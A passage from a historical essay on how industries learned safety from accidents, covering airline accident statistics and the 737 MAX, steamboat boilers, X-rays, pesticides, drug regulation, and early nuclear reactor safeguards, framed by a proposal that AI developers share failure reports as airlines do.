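Analysts also began to study flight recorder data even when nothing had gone wrong. Higgins explains in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that analysts can examine data from every flight and notice, for example, that aircraft are approaching a particular runway too fast or out of line. In 1997 US airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for such patterns together, and agreed not to compete on safety.

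Correcting a dangerous approach before anyone crashes is anticipation, and part of this method began outside the airlines. Flight Safety Australia traces formal safety management systems to the nuclear, oil and gas industries, which had to act before accidents happened.

Higgins wants AI developers to copy the airlines by pooling reports of failures in a shared organisation. He argues that most AI companies now work on safety separately and react to mistakes after they happen. His proposal suits failures that happen often in a mild form before a severe one occurs. Airlines get many such warnings because more aircraft narrowly miss mountains than hit them.

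### Accident rates since the 1930s

Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in more than 89,000 civilian aviation accidents since the Wrights' first flights. Each flight has become much less dangerous, but no single measure covers the whole period, so the table groups figures by measure. Only rows within a group are directly comparable.

| Period | Airlines | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
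| 1930s | United States | Passengers per passenger death | About 50,000 |
| 1952–55 | United States, scheduled | Passenger deaths per million passenger hours | 1.1 |
| 1956–59 | United States, scheduled | Passenger deaths per million passenger hours | 1.0 |
| 1960–63 | United States, scheduled | Passenger deaths per million passenger hours | 1.3 |
| 1957–60 | American Airlines | Accidents per million departures | 24.8 |
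| 1981–86 | American Airlines | Accidents per million departures | 3.8 |
| 1968–77 | World | Boardings per death | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | World | Boardings per death | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | World | Boardings per death | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | World | Boardings per death | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | World | Boardings per death | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | World | Boardings per death | 13.7 million |
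| 2012–16 | World | Flights per fatal accident | 3.5 million |
| 2021–25 | World | Flights per fatal accident | 5.6 million |
| 2025 | World, scheduled | Passengers per death | 12.8 million |

The figures for the 1930s are rough, and the danger in some other countries may have been five times greater. The hourly figures come from the Society of Actuaries' *Aviation Statistics* (1964). They did not fall between 1952 and 1963, although these years included the Comet inquiry, the Grand Canyon collision and the law of 1958. But aircraft were getting faster, so the same risk per hour meant less risk on a given journey. Flying was already far safer than in its early days, with one captain dying for every 830,000 hours that US scheduled airliners flew in 1952–55, compared with one death for about every 1,150 hours of flying in France in 1911.

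Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, calculated deaths per boarding, a measure he prefers because it gives a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. MIT News reports that this risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. The risk was 39 times lower in 2018–22 than in 1968–77.

The last row of the table comes from ICAO, which reported 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025. That is slightly higher than Barnett's rate for 2018–22, but a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). It fell in 2025 but was still above the 2023 rate.

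Organisations also disagree about what to count. ICAO reports four fatal accidents in 2025, but IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight, four of which involved propeller aircraft. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026), which covers larger jets, counts three. It leaves out the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, the deadliest of the year, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including the crash would raise Airbus's rate for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights.

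### Do airlines learn from their own accidents?

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tested whether US airlines learned from accidents by comparing airlines with different histories between 1983 and 1997. They read official reports of accidents and less serious incidents and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They tested whether an airline's record over three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents in the next year. Their main sample had 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year.

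They were most interested in whether an airline learned more from varied causes than from similar ones. They measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10, because its causes are more varied. An accident with a single cause scores zero.

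After adjusting for size, age, profits and the severity of earlier events, Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more past accidents and incidents had slightly lower rates of them later. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. A typical difference in the number of past events predicted a fall of about 0.2 in that rate. A typical difference in the variety of causes within each event predicted a fall of 0.88, more than a fifth of the average. When they measured variety across all of an airline's events, the predicted fall was 1.66.

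One executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to put the covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents looked unrelated until managers realised that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both mistakes. If two pilots had forgotten about ice, the airline might just have blamed the pilots, as the Brooklands committee did. The researchers found that varied experience also predicted fewer pilot errors, which fits this explanation, though the pilots may have learned from the variety themselves.

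Airlines that had more errors of a particular type did not generally have fewer of them later, except in accidents with only one cause. Variety mainly benefited airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience, but the measure of industry experience also reflects new technology and regulation.

Haunschild and Sullivan give good evidence that some airlines learned more than others from their own mistakes, but they do not show how much the rules improved safety. A new rule usually applies to every airline at once, so comparing airlines under the same regulator reveals little about its effect.

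### How much did accidents contribute?

Some improvements would have happened anyway. Airlines wanted jets for their speed, and jet engines also turned out to be more reliable than piston engines. Better weather forecasts served many people besides pilots. Cosgrove credits the fall in accidents to better aircraft, forecasting, navigation, air traffic control, training and maintenance. He reports that engine and aircraft failures caused a smaller share of US accidents in the 1990s than in 1940.

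Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate for each.

| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

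The first two rates come from earlier decades, when forecasting, training and air traffic control were worse, so the aircraft cannot explain the whole improvement. The last two are easier to compare because they cover the same decade, to 2025. Airbus' *Accident Rates* also reports no fatal accidents from loss of control in fourth-generation jets during that decade. But airlines that can afford newer aircraft may also train their pilots better. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since it pioneered this kind of control in airliners and its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

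Even the technical improvements are hard to separate from accidents. The FAA ordered airlines to install ground proximity warnings after the 1974 crash near Dulles. After a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, Congress required equipment that warns pilots about other aircraft. Engineers were already developing both systems before those crashes, but the deaths helped put them into airliners, so the credit belongs to both technology and learning from accidents.

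Barnett divided countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–22, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best, although airlines in both groups can buy the same aircraft models. Part of the gap comes from older aircraft and poorer airports, and grouping countries by safety record guarantees some difference. But a gap this large suggests that training, maintenance and supervision also matter a great deal, and airlines can apply lessons from accidents elsewhere to all three.

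The evidence therefore supports a large role for learning from accidents, but it isn't enough to estimate what percentage of the improvement in safety came from it. Accidents often showed which protection was needed or led governments to require it. Engineers and forecasters developed many of the tools and methods behind these protections, sometimes for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Where the sequence breaks

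IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of their investigation reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with international rules. The rate was 81 per cent in Russia and neighbouring states but 19 per cent in Africa.

Airlines may also fail to adopt a known remedy. Cosgrove wrote in 1994 that some airlines asked manufacturers to remove ground proximity warnings because their national regulators did not require them. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended in 1995 that the water deflector on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, be changed. Air France had not made the changes when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

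The Boeing 737 MAX is a more troubling case, because investigators found the main fault quickly but airlines kept flying the aircraft. Boeing had updated the 1960s design with larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

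Certification should have exposed this danger. A failure that would destroy an aircraft is supposed to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Boeing did not classify a false MCAS activation as that kind of failure, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials who had to approve the aircraft and its training did not know. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

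On 28 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out what to do, and they landed safely. The crew's report did not fully describe what had happened, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning with a different crew. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

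Within days Boeing and the FAA understood that a bad sensor reading had triggered the system. The FAA reminded pilots of the existing procedure for switching off the tail motor, and Boeing began work on new software. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying because it judged that the warning to pilots would be enough until the software was ready.

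On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX after another sensor failure. The pilots switched off the tail motor, as the FAA had advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

In 1954 BOAC resumed Comet flights because its engineers wrongly thought they had covered every likely cause. In 2018 Boeing and the FAA knew the cause, but relied on pilots to compensate for it until engineers could remove it. Boeing had originally underestimated the danger because it made the same assumption about pilots. Grounding the MAX after the first crash would have prevented the second.

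Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back. Pilots must train for such failures in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS, tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who approve designs on its behalf, and ordered a review of assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

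These reforms dealt mainly with design and certification. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft with that type of panel the next day.

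## Technologies whose harms showed late: boilers, X-rays, pesticides and medicines

Few other technologies fail in a way that is as easy to study as an air crash, which happens in seconds and usually leaves wreckage that investigators can examine. Their feedback lag can be compared with aviation's in three parts: the time from first use to the first sign of harm, from that sign until people accept its cause, and from then until an effective rule exists. The Comet went through all three in under three years. Boilers, X-rays and pesticides took decades, and the delays came at different stages.

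### Steamboat boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he thought boilers would explode. His patent expired in 1800, and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first commercially successful steamboat entered service in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that such explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a later estimate of 3,270.

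In "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson argues that people used high-pressure steam before they understood it. Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder but knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or why boilers exploded. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

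Boiler explosions were as visible as air crashes, but people could not agree on what caused them. Some thought water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought water entering an overheated boiler turned into steam all at once. In 1830, after an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers built a small glass boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry. They found that no hydrogen formed, that adding water to overheated steam lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

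They also found that heat weakened any part of a boiler that water did not cover. This helps explain why most explosions happened at or near docks. The engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed the boiler, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept burning and the water level fell. The institute reported on explosions in 1836 but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people who worked on the rivers knew its findings. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report that had a print run of 10,000.

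In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 151 people. Congress then passed a law that required inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check, and it gave them almost no power to stop a boat that failed inspection. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

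A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Every year, inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could also license engineers and order repairs. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case to keep the crew from tampering with it. The water test could expose a weak boiler whatever had weakened it, so it did not depend on any theory of explosions.

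Langlois and his co-authors estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, and used those estimates to calculate accident rates. The totals below are based on their yearly figures and leave out the two years in which Congress passed the laws.

| Period | Deaths in explosions | Person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, before either law | 660 | 2.9 billion | 0.22 |
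| 1839–51, between the laws | 1,320 | 14.8 billion | 0.09 |
| 1853–60, after both laws | 580 | 20.8 billion | 0.03 |

Deaths doubled from the first period to the second, which was equally long, but travel became much safer. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 law. They attribute the improvement to better equipment and practice, and perhaps to changes in ownership that gave owners more reason to supervise their crews. After 1852, explosions per mile averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The 1852 law probably accounts for much of this reduction, but not necessarily all of it, because pumps that kept working while a boat was docked and gauges that showed the water level more clearly had come into wide use just before it.

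This evidence partly supports Leveson. People did use boilers before they understood them well, and thousands of people died. But craftsmen were making boilers safer per mile traveled long before most people in the trade knew why boilers exploded.

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson credits Britain's enforcement of high standards, but *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* points out that explosions on land there did not lead to regular government inspection. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. No American state had a legal boiler code at the time, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published its first code in 1915, as the 1914 edition, and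 states could then write it into law.

Leveson used the history of boilers to warn about software in dangerous machines. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety devices with software. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the manufacturer eventually restored hardware protection. She calls trial and error a proven but very slow way to learn. She also notes that, unlike with steam, even a few accidents could be disastrous in some systems that computers control.

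### X-rays

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays in 1895, and doctors quickly began using them to look at bones. The first signs of harm came within a year. Lambert, in *Radiation*, reports that Thomas Edison and others noted eye and skin injuries in 1896. The American engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed a finger to the rays over several days, injured it badly and warned others. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904.

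The first X-ray operators could not feel the rays and did not know they were dangerous. They often tested a tube by holding a hand in front of it. Even after many people had suffered burns, some doctors blamed static electricity or unusually sensitive skin. The Boston dentist William Rollins insisted in an 1898 letter that X-rays could not burn anyone (Rollins, in *Burning by Röntgen Rays*). He had burned his hand with a tube that gave off no X-rays, which showed that electricity could cause burns but did not rule out X-rays as a cause. In the same year, a Denver doctor complained that newspaper stories about burns were frightening the public and hampering surgeons (Stover, in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*). Rollins soon changed his mind, and between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging doctors to shield their tubes and use as little exposure as possible.

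Cancer took much longer to appear than burns. Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, studied 198 operators who died of skin cancer. On average, chronic skin inflammation appeared about 8 years after they began using X-rays, cancer or the loss of a finger after 20, and death after 30. A study published in 1911 had put the average time to death at nine and a half years. Doctors had been using X-rays for just 15 years by then, so the slower cases were missing. Early studies can therefore make a slow disease look rarer and faster than it is.

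Kemerink and colleagues also estimated a new operator's risk of dying from radiation. A memorial book contained biographies of 404 victims, but nobody had counted the operators who survived. They checked what share of early radiological society members appeared in the book, and used that share to estimate the total number of operators. They put the risk for people who started in 1896 at 13 per cent in Germany and 24 per cent in the United States, though they call these figures somewhat speculative. The estimated risk fell to 1 to 2 per cent for those who started between 1900 and 1908, and to almost zero by 1935.

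Most of this improvement came before any law. The German Radiological Society published the first set of protection rules in 1913, an international committee began setting standards in 1928, and Britain had no specific legal regulations until 1961. Operators had a strong reason to avoid burns, and their precautions also reduced the dose that causes cancer. A better X-ray tube, invented in 1913, lowered doses further. But the warnings did not reach everyone. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) describes buying a machine for his dental practice and being repeatedly assured that he did not need a lead screen. He developed a rash on his fingers in May 1918.

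Small doses of X-rays caused no burns that would have warned patients of harm. Rollins had cautioned doctors against X-raying pregnant women, but the epidemiologist Alice Stewart and her colleagues did not publish evidence linking this practice to leukaemia in children until the late 1950s. Medical authorities at first rejected her work. A later estimate attributed about 75 childhood cancers a year in Britain and 300 in the United States to the practice. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, explains that researchers began to measure the risks of radiation in humans only about half a century after Röntgen's discovery, when epidemiology had developed the necessary methods.

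### Pesticides

American farmers began using arsenic-based insecticides in the 1860s. Some of the harm was easy to trace. When beekeepers noticed their bees dying, entomologists tested whether the spray was the cause. They put a net over a tree with bees in it and sprayed as usual, and most of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming. Orchard owners quickly complied because they needed the bees to pollinate their crops.

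Damage to the soil took longer to show. Morone and Woodhouse report that a few early tests gave cause for concern, but more reassuring results received wider publicity. Farmers could see larger harvests immediately, while arsenic built up in the ground over decades. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million, more than 40 times the natural level, and farmers struggled to keep newly planted trees alive. The arsenic remained in the soil after farmers stopped using it. Morone and Woodhouse wrote in 1988 that it was still reducing rice harvests in parts of the Mississippi Valley.

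Arsenic also remained on fruit. Poisoning scares in Britain between 1891 and 1900 led to limits on residues there and in world trade, but American growers were slow to follow them. In 1919 health officials in Boston began seizing apples and pears, some with more than 20 times the accepted level. In 1925 federal officials destroyed contaminated apples from New Jersey after growers refused to clean them. Britain then threatened to ban American produce, and shippers reduced the arsenic on exported fruit. Arsenic on fruit sold in the United States fell too, but the farm lobby in Congress kept the permitted levels higher than in Britain.

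Farmers wanted insecticides that were less poisonous to people, and in the 1940s many turned to DDT. Its harm to wildlife was harder to recognise because it built up in animals' bodies over time. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew wide attention to the problem in 1962, but Morone and Woodhouse estimate that persuasive evidence of DDT's harm took about 25 years to accumulate. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1972.

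Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. The long lag slowed learning but did not prevent it, and newer pesticides broke down faster than DDT. By the 1980s the average American's expected intake of malathion, a common replacement, was less than 1 per cent of the accepted limit. This is good evidence about consumers, but workers could face much higher exposures. In 1974 the agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders, and withdrew its approval after workers at a Texas factory became severely ill. Morone and Woodhouse also acknowledged that pesticides had done less damage to the environment than anyone could reasonably have expected.

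### Medicines

In September 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the taste and appearance but did not test whether the mixture was safe, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Doctors reported deaths in October, chemists soon identified the poison, and federal inspectors tracked down most of the unsold stock. They seized it on the legal ground that "elixir" implied alcohol, and this product contained none. In June 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

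The cause of the thalidomide disaster was harder to find, because months passed between a mother's dose and the birth, and an individual doctor might see only one or two cases. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it during pregnancy, when it damaged developing limbs and organs. About 10,000 babies were born with malformations, and perhaps 40 per cent of them died in infancy, though these estimates are uncertain and leave out miscarriages. Doctors in Germany and Australia independently identified the cause in 1961. The German company withdrew the drug that November, but women who had already taken it continued to give birth to affected children in 1962.

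The United States largely escaped thalidomide's harms because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug, finding the evidence of its safety inadequate. The manufacturer's American partner had still given samples to doctors, and 17 affected children were born in the country. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but the 1938 safety requirement had already given Kelsey the power to keep it off the market.

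Critics object that people die while they wait for drugs to be approved. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from this than they had gained from avoiding ineffective drugs. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser, so the American law cannot explain the whole decline.

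Beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, provide evidence both for and against slow drug approval. British doctors could prescribe several of them years before American doctors could. In 1981 a Norwegian trial showed that one, timolol, reduced deaths after a heart attack, and American officials approved it for that use later the same year. Critics argued that earlier approval could have saved thousands of lives a year. This assumes that doctors would have prescribed the drugs after heart attacks before there was good proof that they worked. Americans also avoided practolol, a beta-blocker that caused serious eye and abdominal damage in British patients before its maker withdrew it from general use. The harm from delay is hard to measure because when a patient dies waiting for a drug, the records show only a death from heart disease.

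### Collingridge's dilemma

The table compares these histories with the Comet's. Some of its dates are matters of judgement. For example, the Franklin Institute had explained much about boiler explosions by 1836, but the explanation did not reach a wide audience until 1849.

| Technology and harm | First use | First signal | Cause widely accepted | Effective rule or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
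| Comet, metal fatigue | 1952 | 1954 | 1954 | 1954 |
| US steamboat boilers, explosions | 1807 | 1816 | 1849 | 1852 |
| X-rays, injuries to operators | 1896 | 1896 | About 1903 | 1913–28 |
| Arsenic residues on US fruit | 1860s | 1891 | About 1900 | After 1925 |
| DDT, harm to wildlife | 1940s | 1950s | About 1970 | 1972 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoning | September 1937 | October 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 |
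| Thalidomide, malformations | 1957 | 1960 | 1961 | 1961–62 |

David Collingridge's control dilemma, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easy to change only before people know what harm it does. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, accepts that this tension is common but argues that history disproves the claim that people can never control a technology's risks. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways.

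Several of these cases support that argument, because people could have acted early with knowledge or methods they already had. Watt had predicted boiler explosions before high-pressure engines spread, and everyone knew that arsenic was poisonous. A simple animal test would have revealed the danger of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Collingridge's account better fits thalidomide, DDT and the cancers caused by X-rays, because few people had reason to expect those harms.

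The difficulty of changing a technology later also varied, and it depended less on the technology's age than on whether people could keep its benefits while removing the danger. American fruit growers resisted limits on arsenic, as Collingridge would predict. But western steamboat owners supported changes to the inspection system in 1852, partly because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. X-ray operators could shield their tubes without giving up X-rays. Thalidomide was already popular in West Germany when its maker withdrew it, but patients could take other sedatives.

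The table cannot show how often societies escape the dilemma, because it includes only harms that people eventually traced and acted on. It leaves out any technology whose harm nobody has noticed yet. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 offer one way to ease the dilemma, by requiring companies to look for evidence of harm while a drug is still easy to abandon.

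## Nuclear reactors: protection designed before the first accident

Nobody could test a large nuclear reactor the way a drug company tests a new medicine, on animals and then on a few hundred patients, so that only they are harmed if it proves poisonous. The accident people feared was a single huge release of radioactive material, and a realistic test would have meant causing one. Morone and Woodhouse say this is why American regulators could not treat reactors as they had treated pesticides. They had to design protection against accidents that had not yet happened.

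A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. To stop it, operators push in control rods, which absorb neutrons. But the fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and go on producing heat. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, gave a formula for this decay heat in a reactor that has been running for a long time:

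P = 0.07 P₀ / t^0.2,

where P₀ is the reactor's normal power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown. A reactor that normally produces 250,000 kilowatts of heat would still produce 17,500 kilowatts after one second and about 1,800 after a day. Without cooling, that heat could melt the fuel and release the fission products, which after a day would still be as radioactive as 300 tons of radium.

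The three men sat on the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor hazards. They did not expect a reactor to explode like a bomb. They compared the violence of a runaway chain reaction to a car crash, but warned that the radioactivity it released might force the evacuation of a large city. They argued that reactor staff accepted the danger knowingly but people living nearby did not, so operators had a moral obligation to protect the public. They also thought it was only luck that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone.

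### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Runaway chain reactions had killed two people by then, though not in reactors. Both worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Its physicists had calculated before the first bomb test that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but some of their laboratory experiments were much less cautious. To find out how close a piece of plutonium was to starting a chain reaction, they surrounded it by hand with materials that reflected neutrons back into it.

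On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core with only a guard present. His instruments showed that one more brick would start a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the core. He knocked it off at once, but died 25 days later.

The laboratory tightened its rules but still allowed work by hand. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment on the same core to several colleagues. He held up the top half of a metal shell with a screwdriver instead of using the spacers that would have kept the shell from closing. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin threw off the top half, but he died of radiation sickness nine days later. The others in the room survived the initial exposure.

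Los Alamos then began running such experiments by remote control. The change required no new understanding of the hazard, because the physicists already knew what would happen if the shell closed.

### Distance, containment and redundancy

In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of outside scientists under Edward Teller. The committee's main precaution was to keep reactors away from people. It wanted each reactor surrounded by an inner zone with no residents and an outer zone with no more than 10,000, and it made both zones larger for more powerful reactors.

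The AEC had planned to build a reactor for testing materials at Argonne National Laboratory, just outside Chicago. The committee ruled that it was too large to be so close to a city. Argonne's own director, Walter Zinn, agreed. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, that for a country with so much land and money, "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury". The AEC built its test station in the Idaho desert, about 40 miles from the small city of Idaho Falls.

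At such a site researchers could use trial and error. They let a small water-cooled reactor called BORAX-I run out of control more than 200 times, and each time it shut itself down because boiling water slowed the chain reaction. On 22 July 1954 they tried to destroy it. *Effect Of “Runaway” Reactors*, a 1955 newspaper report, compares the resulting explosion to a few pounds of TNT. The site's remoteness did not protect the staff. In January 1961 an operator at SL-1, a small army reactor at the station, pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The reactor exploded and killed all three men on duty.

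The AEC made one major exception to remote siting. Scientists at the Knolls laboratory, which General Electric (GE) ran near Schenectady, New York, wanted to build a reactor about ten miles from any heavily populated area. The committee accepted the site without enthusiasm because it feared that moving the project to Idaho would end the laboratory's reactor research. To ease the committee's concerns, the scientists proposed to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. The sphere had to survive an explosion in the core and then the reaction of the sodium coolant with water and air. The AEC agreed, and containment later became standard at American nuclear power stations.

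Neither precaution suited a submarine. Its crew could not get away from the reactor, it often docked in large cities, and engineers could not fit an adequate containment structure into the hull. They concentrated instead on preventing accidents by building components to withstand the worst conditions they thought credible and adding redundancy, so that if one part failed, another could do its job.

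Redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. If two pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both will then fail together once in 10,000. But if one flood can stop both pumps, the second adds no protection against floods. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* attributes a 1958 accident at an Idaho test reactor to a fault that affected instruments shared by the reactor's control and shutdown systems.

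By the late 1950s the AEC required power stations to have containment and redundancy. Each station needed two independent outside power supplies, more than one way to insert the control rods, and an emergency system to cool the core. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces this use of several layers of protection to a military strategy of holding successive lines against an advancing enemy.

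### The maximum credible accident

The AEC still had to decide how strong a containment building should be. It had no record of serious accidents at power stations to work from, so it asked engineers to imagine one. The calculation went roughly as follows.

1. List the sequences of failures that could release fission products.
2. Exclude those that experts judged incredible. These included the bursting of the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core.
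3. Choose the worst sequence that remains, known as the *maximum credible accident*. For American water-cooled reactors, one candidate was a sudden break in a main cooling pipe, followed by failure of the emergency cooling.
4. Calculate the heat and pressure inside the building, how much radioactive material would leak out, how the weather would spread it, and what dose people nearby would receive.
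5. Require a building and a site that would protect the public from that accident.

*The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the industry, explains that the calculated doses also determined the size of the area around the reactor where nobody could live, and of the surrounding area where the population had to stay small.

The weakest step in this method was excluding accident sequences judged not credible, because a wrong judgement could leave the public with no protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, objects that later risk studies also assumed pressure vessels could not fail, although a brittle vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.

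A 1957 government study, WASH-740, estimated that a reactor accident in which both emergency cooling and containment failed could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover, after a GE executive warned that his company would otherwise stop work on a plant it was building. The combined $560 million was 8 per cent of the property damage estimated in the study.

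### Permission to build before the answers were known

The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Under a 1954 law, a company needed one approval to build a reactor and another to load fuel and run it, so it could start building while safety questions remained open. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials knew this was debatable but saw no alternative if nuclear power was to develop quickly.

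In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders were more complex than water-cooled reactors, and engineers understood them less well. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan and issued a construction permit with the word "conditional" added.

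The AEC still required the companies to answer the safety questions before they could load fuel. But by then the companies would have spent a great deal of money, which made it harder to refuse them. Fermi 1 eventually received its licence. In October 1966 a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the reactor, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt, though nobody was hurt.

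### Larger reactors and the limits of containment

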